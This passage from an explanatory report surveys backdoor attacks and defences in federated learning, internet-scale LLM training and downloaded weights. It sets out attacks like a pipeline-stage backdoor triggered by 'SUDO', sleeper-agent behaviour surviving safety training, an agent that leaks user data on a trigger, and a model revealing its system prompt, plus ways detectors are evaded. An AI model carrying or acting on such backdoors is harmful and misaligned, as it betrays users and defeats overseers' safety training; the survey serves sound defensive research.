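Filters are designed to remove malicious updates before averaging, usually by clustering updates that point in similar directions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the outlier test can include it in the training objective to produce a backdoored update that looks normal.

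Even without such an attacker, results for the same filter can differ widely. FLAME clusters the updates, removes the outliers, clips the rest and adds noise. Dao and colleagues found that it caught 11.5% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, and that the pixel-trigger attack succeeded 84.2% of the time, more often than under plain averaging. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested FLAME on the same dataset and type of network. It caught 99.8% of the malicious participants and held the attack's success rate to 1.9%, but it also flagged 32% of the honest participants and lowered accuracy by seven points.

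The two tests used very different federations. Abacha and colleagues had 20 participants, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. The attackers trained for five passes over their data and the honest participants for two. In the other test, an average round had one attacker among ten participants, and the attack began only after the model had converged. Four similar updates in every round are probably much easier to cluster than one that appears only in some rounds.

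FedSurrogate itself tries to avoid rejecting honest participants with unusual data. It works in four steps:

1. For each layer of the network, the server measures how far the participants' updates disagree in direction, and it keeps the five layers with the most disagreement.
2. It clusters the participants by their updates to those layers and provisionally trusts the largest cluster.
3. It scores every participant over many rounds, and uses the scores to expel attackers from the trusted group and readmit honest participants.
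4. If a participant still looks malicious, the server replaces its five suspect layers with those of a similar trusted participant and gives the result less weight.

With 20% of participants malicious, attack success stayed below 2.1% on four image datasets. The filter wrongly flagged at most 9.1% of honest participants in the main tests. It also resisted three attacks designed to evade it or to poison only a few layers, although the researchers had written two of these themselves. When the researchers raised the malicious share, attack success stayed below 1.6% up to 35%, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

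The scores depend on the same participants taking part repeatedly, which suits a group of hospitals. But phones in the Japanese Gboard run took part too rarely to build much history. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, also rely on reputations built up over rounds. They report attack success rates of about 1.1 to 11% on traffic signs, compared with 23 to 76% for two earlier defences.

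Attackers are also no longer limited to fixed triggers. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, flip the signs of a small share of the least important weights, typically 1%, and adjust the trigger to suit the altered model. With 4 malicious participants out of 20, their backdoor survived three defences that try to erase backdoors from the global model. One defence prunes the model, and the other two train the next global model to imitate the combined outputs of all the participants' models.

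Dao and colleagues tested an attack called IBA, which also optimises its trigger. It succeeded 100% of the time against all six filters they tried, even though one of them, a version of Multi-Krum that was given the number of attackers, removed 82% of the malicious updates. But optimised triggers of this kind fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began. Part of the attack's success therefore comes from adversarial examples, which no filter on updates could prevent.

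Some published results also come from faulty code. Dao and colleagues found that most attacks added the trigger after the software had rescaled the image, whereas a real attacker can only change the original picture. The code for one attack contained a mistake that badly weakened the filter the attack was supposed to beat.

### Adding noise for differential privacy

Participant-level differential privacy mathematically guarantees that training would be almost as likely to produce the same model if any one participant had not taken part. To achieve this, the server clips every update and adds random noise to the average. The method is meant to protect privacy, but it should also make backdoors harder to plant, because each participant barely affects the model. The guarantee is weaker for a group of participants acting together.

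Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and added noise as a defence, with 1,000 participants in a round. The attackers knew the clipping bound, because the server sends it to every participant, and kept their updates just inside it. They could still plant the backdoor when 5% of the participants in the round were malicious, though only for some sentences. With a bound of 15, five of the ten test sentences would have needed larger updates than the bound allowed. Tighter bounds and stronger noise stopped the attack but greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

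### Voting and certificates

Testing the defences described so far against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Certified defences offer a proof instead. In one approach, the server divides the participants into separate groups, trains one model per group and decides each prediction by a majority vote of the models. A malicious participant can corrupt only its own group's model.

Suppose 20 groups of clients each train a model, and 16 of the models classify a handwritten digit as "three" while 4 classify it as "eight". In the worst case, each attacker is in a different group whose model had answered correctly, and switches that model's vote to "eight", which shrinks the lead by two. With five attackers, the correct answer still wins by 11 to 9. A sixth makes it a tie. The certified accuracy for m attackers is the share of test images on which the correct answer's lead would survive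 m such switches. It holds for any attack, including new ones.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 participants, each of whom had examples of only two of the ten classes. Earlier work had assigned participants to groups at random, which left some groups without examples of several classes. *CARVY-FL* has each participant train for one pass, clusters the resulting updates to guess who has similar data, and then spreads similar participants across different groups. On MNIST, certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious participants, compared with two for random groups. The certified accuracy of a single global model fell to almost 0% with one malicious participant, because the definition assumes that an attacker controls the entire output of any model it helps to train. In actual attacks, one to three malicious participants were still enough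 to push attack success on a single model to nearly 100%.

The certificate treats the groups as fixed, but the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate its first update to influence which group the server puts it in. A more basic limit is that twenty groups can never outvote more than about ten attackers, however small a share of the participants those attackers are. If 0.01% of the 8.5 million phones that contributed to the Japanese Gboard model were malicious, the operator would need more than 1,700 separate models to outvote those 850 phones.

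Another kind of certified defence uses a single model and adds noise to its weights. Fang and Chen point out that its guarantee covers only triggers up to a limited size. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, this method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.1%, compared with 74.2% for a voting ensemble and 86.6% for plain averaging.

### Inspecting updates or hiding them

Medians, Krum and outlier filters require individual updates, but secure aggregation hides these from the server and gives it only their sum. Dao and colleagues state that their server can read every update. An operator who turns off secure aggregation to run a filter can also work out which words a person has typed.

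Clipping seems easier to reconcile with privacy, because each phone could clip its own update before masking it. But an attacker would skip that step, so the server needs evidence that each hidden update is within the limit. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* suggested range proofs, which show cryptographically that a hidden number lies between two limits without revealing it. A phone would send its masked update with a proof that the norm is at most M, and the server would reject any update without a valid proof. The difficulty in 2019 was the amount of computation, since each phone would have to produce a proof covering every weight in the model.

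An efficient proof of this kind would make clipping possible under secure aggregation, though gradual attacks would still get past it. A median or Krum would be harder to provide, because the protocol would have to compare participants' updates with one another while keeping them secret. Alternatively, attested servers could clip or filter updates inside sealed hardware, using a program that outsiders can verify, without showing the updates to the operator.

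Voting with random groups largely avoids the conflict, since the server needs only one sum per group. But a sum over five participants hides each participant's update less well than a sum over thousands. The server must also read individual updates before it can form the improved groups in CARVY-FL.

### The case that the danger is exaggerated

The sceptics' first argument comes from *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, mostly at Google. They trained a model on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens written by 30 particular people as ones. The unprotected model was vulnerable when 3.3% of participants were malicious, which meant one attacker in every round. The attack was much weaker when fewer than 1% were malicious.

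In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A clipping bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, even though the attacker knew the bound. A bound of 5 only weakened the attack, and adding a little random noise weakened it further. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because the noise is far too small to give a useful privacy guarantee.

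Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro repeated the experiment on text in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), and the defence worked less well. On Reddit comments, the attack still succeeded 60 to 70% of the time on three backdoor tasks after clipping. On a set of tweets, it succeeded 43% of the time with clipping alone and 35% with weak noise added.

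Wang and colleagues subtitled *Attack of the Tails* "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about honest participants' data. Sun and colleagues let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens, so honest training kept repairing the damage. Wang and colleagues chose inputs that almost no honest participant has, such as the Southwest planes. An operator cannot tell in advance which kind of input an attacker will pick, but an attacker who has read both papers will pick the rare kind.

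Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of them also at Google, argue more broadly that large-scale attacks would not be worth the cost. Many papers assume that attackers control up to 25% of participants. Gboard has roughly one billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million devices. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into their operating systems, rent a network of hacked phones, or compromise a popular app. They would then have to evade Android's tampering checks and keep their malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone able to do this could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of phones, but would probably control the server too, and could attack without compromising any participants.

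Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only corrupt data on a device, and 0.01% for those who can alter the updates. At these levels, even plain averaging produced usable models, though attacks still reduced their accuracy. On a handwriting task, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of participants submitted crafted updates. With clipping or another robust rule, attacks by 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. The researchers conclude that simple clipping is enough and that more elaborate defences add little.

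But all their experiments test untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on every kind of input, so the result does not carry over to backdoors. Every honest participant's data counteract an untargeted attack by pushing the model back towards correct answers. A backdoor attacker instead changes the model's behaviour on inputs that honest data may never include, without lowering overall accuracy. In Dao and colleagues' tests, for example, clipping barely weakened a gradual backdoor.

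Their estimates of how many attackers are realistic do apply to backdoors, but the threat at those levels depends on whether the server clips updates. 0.01% is also the share of attackers with which Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached an average success rate of 50% on Reddit, without clipping. Clipping leaves that share with very little influence. In a Gboard round of 6,500 phones, 0.01% would put an attacker in about every second round, and over 3,000 rounds the attackers would submit some 1,950 updates. If the server clipped each update to a maximum size M and divided by 6,500, all of them together could directly move the model by at most 0.3M. That is probably too little for most of the attacks tested so far. A backdoor in a few rarely used weights might need less, but none of these studies tested one at such a low share.

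### How many attackers the tests assume

| Test | Participants | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues (untargeted attacks, phone-like federations) | 1,000 to 34,000 | Up to 1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 3,383 | 0.33% and 3.3% |
| Nakada and colleagues (voting, actual attacks) | 100 | Up to 11% |
| Dao and colleagues (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST) | 100 and 3,550 | 10% |
| Abacha and colleagues | 20 | 20%, with a further test up to 45% |
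| Fang and Chen | 20 | 20% |

If 10% of the 8.5 million phones behind the Japanese Gboard model were malicious, that would be 850,000 phones. The same percentage is plausible in a small federation of hospitals, but Shejwalkar and colleagues think crafted updates are unlikely there too, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That argument applies better to deliberate sabotage by a member than to an attack by an intruder or a disgruntled employee.

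The attackers' share of the population also doesn't show how often they take part, yet Lian and colleagues found that most studies of distributed backdoors report only the share. Participation affects how well an attack works. Xie and colleagues had tested the split-trigger attack with every attacker present in each round, but when Dao and colleagues selected attackers at random, it did worse than an ordinary pixel trigger.

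### What deployed systems use

In 2022 Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that deployed federated applications used plain averaging as their only aggregation rule because it is so efficient. Their examples of federated learning in practice included Gboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank. Since then Google has moved some Gboard models to a system in which phones no longer compute updates, so rules for combining phones' updates do not apply there. The federation of US nuclear-security laboratories controls who may join, which reduces the number of possible attackers but does not limit what an admitted member can submit.

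The attacks in these papers all ran in simulation, and none of the papers documents a backdoor in a production system. This is weak evidence that none has existed, because backdoors are hard to notice and an operator who found one would have little reason to publicise it.

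## Experiments on language models trained jointly by strangers

The models in those simulations are small enough for every participant to hold a complete copy. Large language models need far more hardware, and a single company usually trains each one in a data centre it controls. Several recent projects have instead trained them over the internet, partly on outsiders' machines.

### How the participants divide the work

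Joint training takes the fewest resources when participants exchange only adapters. They all start from the same pre-trained model, and each trains an adapter on its own data. The data often consist of requests paired with good answers, which teach a model to follow instructions. When a server averages the adapters, the method is called federated instruction tuning. In the decentralised version, each participant, or node, averages its adapter with those of a few neighbours, without a server.

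Participants can also split the data, with each training a complete copy of the model. This works like ordinary federated learning, except that the text is usually public and the organisers decide who trains on which part.

If a model is too big for one participant's machine, the participants can split it between them. A language model is a stack of layers, and pipeline parallelism cuts the stack into consecutive stages that run on different machines. The first stage turns text into lists of numbers called activations. The middle stages transform the activations in turn, and the last stage uses them to predict the next word. Correction signals called gradients then travel back through the stages, and each machine uses them to adjust its own layers. A participant running a middle stage receives activations and gradients but doesn't see the text.

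### Who may join, and what the organisers check

The largest open project, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), split the data among at least 70 participants. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion word fragments. Anyone could join through a blockchain, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Only approved participants could help train two earlier internet-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience.

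On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and a validator selected 16.9 of them. The validator measured the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, before and after applying some of the updates. An update had to improve predictions on the text assigned to that participant more than on other text, which helps expose anyone who copies someone else's work. The system also rescaled updates relative to their median size, so nobody could replace the model with one very large update.

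A poisoned update can also do the useful work that these checks reward. An attacker could train honestly on the assigned text and mix in a few examples with a trigger. The update would still lower the loss on ordinary text, so it would probably pass, for the same reason that a backdoored classifier passes an accuracy test.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, over 40 days with help from 330 outside machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Pluralis split the model into seven stages, ran the first and last itself, and let outsiders join the five in between. Several machines held copies of each stage, and every 20 training steps they averaged a rotating 5% of its weights.

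An admission service can check four things about a new machine:

- whether its hardware and connection are fast enough
- whether it runs an unmodified copy of the training software
- whether other machines can reach it
- who is responsible for it, so that the organisers can ban a person as well as a machine

The service also chooses the stage. After that, the operator can supervise the machine only indirectly. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no privileged channel for confirming that an admitted machine does its work. Pluralis's own machines calculate the averages, but they use an ordinary weighted average that gives more weight to machines that have processed more examples. Each machine keeps its own count of examples, so an attacker who got around the software check could try to inflate it.

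Outsiders had much less influence over INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Anyone could contribute a machine to generate attempts at mathematics and programming problems, but only trusted central machines updated the weights.

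To check those attempts, the organisers required each contributor to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which a trusted validator recomputed to confirm that the contributor had run the right model. A formula assigned the problems, so contributors could not pick easy ones. They also checked for answers cut short to save computing time and for text from a smaller model. However, contributors' machines ran the generated programs, and one of the listed checks only required reported rewards to fall within set limits. Unless a validator also recalculated the rewards, a contributor could still have reported that a bad program had passed its tests.

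### Planting a backdoor from one stage

In April 2026, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues presented what they believe is the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism, in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*. The victims fine-tune Llama 3.2, an open-weight model with a billion weights, on conversations about finance. Four machines each hold four of the model's layers, and the attacker controls only the second machine. The attacker wants the model to answer dangerous requests, such as how to make malware, whenever the prompt ends with the word "SUDO".

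The attack has two phases:

1. Before the joint training starts, the attacker downloads the same public model and trains a private copy to answer dangerous requests when "SUDO" is present and refuse them otherwise. The attacker changes only the four layers that they will later control, then records how much each weight in them has changed.
2. During the joint training, the attacker adds a tenth of that recorded change to their stage every 25 steps. After ten additions, at step 250, the stage has received the whole change.

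The model still learned the finance task, and its loss on held-out conversations was nearly the same as without the attack. But adding the trigger cut the share of aligned answers to dangerous requests from 80% to 6%, as judged by a separate model. The share without the trigger was only 80% partly because fine-tuning can itself weaken a model's safety training. Even when fine-tuned without an attack, the model gave unsafe answers to about 20% of the requests.

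The researchers then trained the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, and the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time. The same safety training erased the backdoor when they had added the whole change at the start instead of in ten parts. Perhaps the finance training had already weakened that backdoor, while the repeated additions kept renewing the one added in parts.

### Why a few layers are enough

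The attacker never sees the word "SUDO" during the joint training, but the word changes the activations that the first stage produces, and those activations pass through the attacker's layers. In the private copy, the attacker trains these layers to respond to that change with activations that lead the later layers, which still work as usual, to comply instead of refuse.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only modestly, so layers the attacker prepared using the public version still fit the other layers during joint training. The attacker also does not need the finance data, because the backdoor is unrelated to finance. Ersoy and colleagues say the attack works whatever the model is learning, although their main experiment used only one dataset.

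So the attacker needs a complete copy of the model that joint training started from, but not the jointly trained model itself. They must also know where the model is split into stages, or prepare a separate change for every stage they might receive. Both requirements are realistic when strangers fine-tune an open-weight model. Pluralis-8B, by contrast, was trained from random weights and outsiders held only one stage each, so there was no finished public model on which to prepare the attack.

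Running copies of a stage on several machines would also hinder an attacker, because averaging the copies would dilute the attacker's changes. Ersoy and colleagues had one machine per stage, so nothing diluted the changes. The Pluralis run recorded 669 joins and 607 departures, which suggests that about 60 outside machines were connected at the end, or roughly 12 for each open stage. If those 12 machines have equal weight in the average, an attacker would have to multiply the change by 12 to offset the dilution, as in model replacement.

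### What SENTINEL checks between stages

Robust averaging compares updates to the same weights, so it cannot compare one stage with another. *SENTINEL*, by Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), also at Pluralis, checks the activations and gradients that pass between stages. Trusted machines sit between the stages and keep a running average of the signals from each one. They compare each new signal with that average in four ways, including the size of the difference and the share of numbers whose sign has flipped. SENTINEL bans a machine that exceeds the limit five times, or immediately if the deviation is extreme. After 100 clean steps in a row, it removes one violation from a machine's record.

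The system needs a starting period with only honest machines, which usually lasted 1,000 steps in the tests. It also assumes that fewer than half the machines in each stage are malicious. It guards against cheating in the signals sent between stages, but not when copies of the same stage average their weights.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL only on attacks that damage training. Their attackers sent zeros, random numbers, outdated values or signals with added noise. Sending zeros as activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76 without protection, but with SENTINEL the loss was 3.81. When three of the eight machines in each stage used a mixture of attacks, the system caught 87 to 92% of them, depending on the dataset. Between 8 and 18% of the machines it flagged were honest.

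The detector missed some attacks completely, such as randomly flipping the signs of 1 to 30% of the numbers in a gradient. These did little harm, raising the loss to at most 3.99. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, attackers who stay below the detection limit can push training only a limited distance from where it would otherwise settle. This limits how badly they can damage the model, but it may not prevent a backdoor, because a backdoored model has almost the same loss as a clean one and the attacker may need to push training only a small distance.

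The SENTINEL researchers list backdoors among the threats they do not address. SENTINEL might detect the version of Ersoy and colleagues' attack that adds the whole change at once, since this could visibly alter the stage's activations. Ten small additions would be harder to detect, especially as the running average would adapt to each one. And if no training text contains "SUDO", the altered layers never produce their most suspicious activations while SENTINEL is monitoring them.

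An older approach is to have a second machine repeat all the work and then compare the results. Dolatabadi and colleagues credit it with catching every attack in their comparison, but it halves the training speed. It could in principle also expose a secretly altered stage, if the second machine kept its own honest copy of the weights.

### How a poisoned adapter spreads

An attacker that shares adapters can affect nodes it has no direct contact with. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed this in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), using 16 simulated nodes, each connected to three neighbours. They divided the training data unevenly, as studies of federated instruction tuning do, and used two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. One attacker inserted the word "BadMagic" into 600 of its own requests and replaced the answers with a fixed refusal.

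After 24 rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused 48 to 63% of requests containing the trigger, averaged over the last three rounds, although none of them had trained on a poisoned example. They had picked up the backdoor by averaging their adapters with the attacker's, and then passed it on to their own neighbours. In one of the four combinations of model and dataset, the worst-affected honest node refused 78%, compared with 5% without an attacker. That node had looked almost normal for the first twelve rounds, even on requests with the trigger.

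The researchers' defence, CHORUS, has each node test its neighbours' adapters before averaging them. In the first test, the node gives an adapter a few example requests and answers, including one where a request containing an arbitrary odd word is refused, and then a new request containing the same word. A backdoored adapter is much more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even though the node does not know the real trigger. All nodes that received the adapter compare results and vote on it.

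The second test looks for a memorised refusal, using the node's own adapter as a reference:

1. The node prompts the neighbour's adapter in ways that should produce a helpful answer and collects phrases that keep recurring, including any unexpected refusals. It pools these phrases with those that other recipients found.
2. It measures how much more likely each adapter becomes to produce a phrase after seeing it in an example.
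3. It divides the neighbour's increase by its own. If the result is below 0.1, it rejects the neighbour's adapter.

An adapter that has memorised the phrase has little left to learn from the example, so it should react much less than one that has never learned the phrase. In the main experiment, showing the receiving adapter the attacker's refusal raised its score by 1.07 on a logarithmic scale, making each word fragment nearly three times as likely on average. The score of the attacker's adapter fell by 0.08. The ratio of the two changes was −0.07, so the node rejected the attacker's adapter.

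With both tests running, attack success among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2%, about as low as if the attacker's identity had been known. The tests wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, and training took three to four times as long. An outlier filter designed for federated learning rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

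### When a node's own adapter is a bad reference

The comparison works only if the receiving node is clean. If the node's own adapter has already memorised the refusal, an example hardly changes that adapter either. CHORUS may then discard the refusal as a common phrase or skip the comparison, leaving only the first test. This could happen to a node that started from an infected adapter or accepted a poisoned one in an earlier round. It could also happen to every node if their shared pre-trained model already contained the backdoor.

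CHORUS also needs most of each node's neighbours to be honest, so a node with three neighbours can have at most one attacker among them. Tests with two and three attackers among the 16 nodes stayed within this limit, and the defence still caught every attacker.

Backdoors whose output varies with the request are probably a bigger problem for CHORUS. Biswas and colleagues tested only backdoors that cause refusals, and the first test looks for a list of phrases such as "I cannot". The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted instead makes a model comply when it should refuse. Its answers depend on the request, so CHORUS has no single phrase to recover. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code would pose the same difficulty.

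The researchers tried an attacker who knew the first test and trained an adapter to pass it. By round 15 the adapter passed the first test, but the second still detected it. They did not report trying an attacker who trained the adapter to pass the second test, for example by varying the wording of the refusal.

### How closely the tests resemble the real projects

| Project or test | Weights | Participants | Malicious share |
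|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At least 70, about 17 per round | Unknown |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Open to anyone, but only to generate attempts | Unknown |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 outside machines over 40 days | Unknown |
| Ersoy and colleagues | 1 billion | 4, one per stage | 1 of 4 |
| Biswas and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | 16 | 1 to 3 of 16 |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | 0.4 to 4 billion | 64 to 256 | Mostly 25 to 37.5% of each stage |

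These experiments match the projects in size more closely than the usual simulation with 100 participants matches a phone federation. One attacker is about 6% of 16 nodes, and also about 6% of the roughly 17 participants whose updates entered an average Covenant round. But Covenant's participants exchanged updates to a whole model during its initial training, before it had learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. CHORUS depends on both abilities, so it would not work there without major changes.

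The cost of joining also affects how many places one attacker could plausibly control. In Covenant, each place would take eight expensive processors. Pluralis accepted consumer graphics cards, so one person could more easily supply several machines, although identity checks might reveal the connection. That person could not choose a stage, but if the model was being fine-tuned from public weights, they could prepare a backdoor for every stage in advance.

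## Experiments with downloaded weights: planting a backdoor that survives fine-tuning

A malicious publisher of a pre-trained model can plant a backdoor more easily than an attacker in federated learning. Nobody averages the publisher's weights with other weights, and the publisher can keep training until the backdoor works and the main-task accuracy is acceptable. But many users fine-tune the model, which changes some of the weights that hold the backdoor, much as honest participants' updates do in federated learning. The danger to these users depends on how much of the backdoor remains after fine-tuning.

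### From US to Swedish traffic signs

In 2017, Gu and colleagues used traffic signs to test whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. They trained a network to classify US signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings, and planted a backdoor triggered by a small sticker at the bottom of the sign. Before any fine-tuning, the network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

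They then acted as a user who downloads such a network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five categories. Following common practice, this user kept the early layers, which detect edges and shapes, and retrained only the last three from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks in per cent.

| US network the user started from | Ordinary signs | Signs with the sticker |
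|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored, strengthened by a factor of 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Backdoored, strengthened by a factor of 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The backdoor survived fine-tuning in a weak form. The sticker lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the backdoored network's by 13.3. The backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the clean one on ordinary signs, so a user choosing between them by that measure would have picked the backdoored one.

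Gu and colleagues noticed three groups of neurons, the network's computing units, that became active only when the sticker was in the picture. These neurons were in the last layer that the user kept. Multiplying their input weights made the backdoor stronger but lowered accuracy on pictures without the sticker. The 25% drop in accuracy mentioned in the paper's abstract matches the gap between the network without the backdoor and the version with these weights multiplied by 20.

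The backdoor could survive this test easily because the user never changed the layers that held it. The sticker made the Swedish network less accurate, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong label it gave.

The researchers also looked at how people obtained models at the time. The most popular collection, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models on a page that an attacker could have edited. Of these, 22 had no checksum, a short code that lets a user confirm that a file has not changed. For one well-liked model, the checksum did not match the file, and nobody had mentioned this in its 24 comments. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the checksum.

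### Fine-tuning every weight

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studies a harder case for the attacker, in which the user fine-tunes all the weights. The experiments used BERT, a language model that developers often adapted to classify text. The user fine-tunes it to recognise positive film reviews, toxic posts or spam. The attacker wants the finished classifier to label any text containing the trigger as positive, harmless or legitimate. The triggers were rare two-letter strings.

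The attacker does not know the user's training settings. In one version of the test, the attacker has the user's dataset, which is realistic if that dataset is public. In the other, the attacker has only a dataset from a similar task, such as Amazon product reviews instead of film reviews.

To see how fine-tuning affects a backdoor, write P for the loss on inputs with the trigger, which is low when the backdoor works, and F for the loss on the user's own task. The gradients ∇P and ∇F list how steeply each loss rises as each weight increases. A step of fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that lowers F, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. To a first approximation, it changes the backdoor's loss by

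change in P ≈ −η × (∇P · ∇F)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is negative, the user's training works against the backdoor, and P rises. If it is zero, the backdoor stays as it was.

Suppose a model has only two weights, one in the embedding of the trigger word and one that the model uses for every text, and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose also that ∇P is (−4, −1), so the backdoor depends mostly on the embedding. The user's data never contain the trigger word, so fine-tuning does not change its embedding, and ∇F might be (0, 2). The sum is (−4)(0) + (−1)(2) = −2, and P rises by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The whole increase comes from the shared weight, although the embedding matters four times as much to the backdoor.

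Kurita and colleagues designed their attack to survive fine-tuning. They stored much of the backdoor in the trigger words' embeddings and trained the other weights to avoid conflicts between the gradients for the backdoor and for fine-tuning. For the sentiment classifier, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 100%, whether the attacker had the user's data or a substitute dataset. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.2 to 92.4%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. For the toxic-post classifier, the attack success rate was between 96.7 and 100%.

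Simpler poisoned training was less reliable. In one test with substitute data, it succeeded only 14.5% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell to 83.1%.

Spam filters were much harder to attack. With the user's data, the full attack got 58% of spam past the filter and barely affected the filter's ordinary performance. With substitute data, about as much spam got through, but the filter became so bad at sorting ordinary email that a user would have noticed. The researchers suspect that most spam contains such obvious signs, like repeated promises of quick riches, that a few odd words cannot outweigh them.

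They also made the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, into triggers for positive sentiment, again with a 100% success rate. The user in this test fine-tuned the model on film reviews, which rarely mention such companies. Fine-tuning the same model on business news would probably weaken the backdoor, because many examples would contain a trigger with the correct label.

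### What later experiments measured

Developers of language models usually add training meant to make them safe. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training removes hidden behaviour set off by triggers such as the year. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), the behaviour persisted through further training on example answers, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor from one stage of a divided model, and it also survived safety training.

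In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are language models that act by calling tools or operating websites. Their backdoor made an agent send the user's private information to an attacker's server whenever the trigger appeared in something the agent read. They used two standard tests: τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites.

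The researchers planted the backdoors using high poison rates, 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. They then fine-tuned the agents on clean data, as a developer who downloaded them might. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples, of which 70 were airline tasks and the rest general tool use. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. For WebArena, they used the dataset from the original attack with every malicious example removed, and the success rate stayed at 100%. Both agents at first got better at their ordinary tasks.

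Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. The researchers took an agent with a 5% poison rate and trained it on 200 clean shop tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes, it completed 45.3% of its test tasks, up from 35.4%, but the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% before. No training task contained the trigger, so the training never penalised the hidden behaviour. Even with the trigger present, a reward for completing tasks might not have penalised that behaviour, because an agent can leak data and still finish the task.

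In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so the text itself can be ordinary. In one test, a model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it, once the input reached about 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers planted this backdoor with programming data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, which reduced the attack success rate to about 40%. The model sorted the news correctly 91.55% of the time, compared with 91.68% for one without a backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal that the backdoor remained.

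In one experiment, fine-tuning removed a backdoor almost completely from one speech model but left much of it in another. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, made a particular person's voice the trigger, so that a model replaced whatever that person said with a fixed phrase. They tested whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning with the voices of two actors. In Whisper-medium, a transcription model from OpenAI, it worked on 55% of one actor's recordings and 66% of the other's before fine-tuning, and on 2.3% and 0% after fine-tuning on an unrelated collection of speech. In a version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, the same fine-tuning lowered the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

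### Why the results differ so much

| Backdoor | What the user did next | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues, film reviews | Fine-tuned all weights with standard settings | 100% |
| Kurita and colleagues, film reviews | The same, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches | 50 to 63% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, websites | Fine-tuned on the clean part of the original data | 100% |
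| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Fine-tuned on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples | Above 90% |
| Wen and colleagues, system prompt | Fine-tuned on news classification | About 40% |
| Krčo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni | Fine-tuned on unrelated speech | 32.5% |
| Krčo and colleagues, Whisper-medium | Fine-tuned on unrelated speech | 0 to 2.3% |

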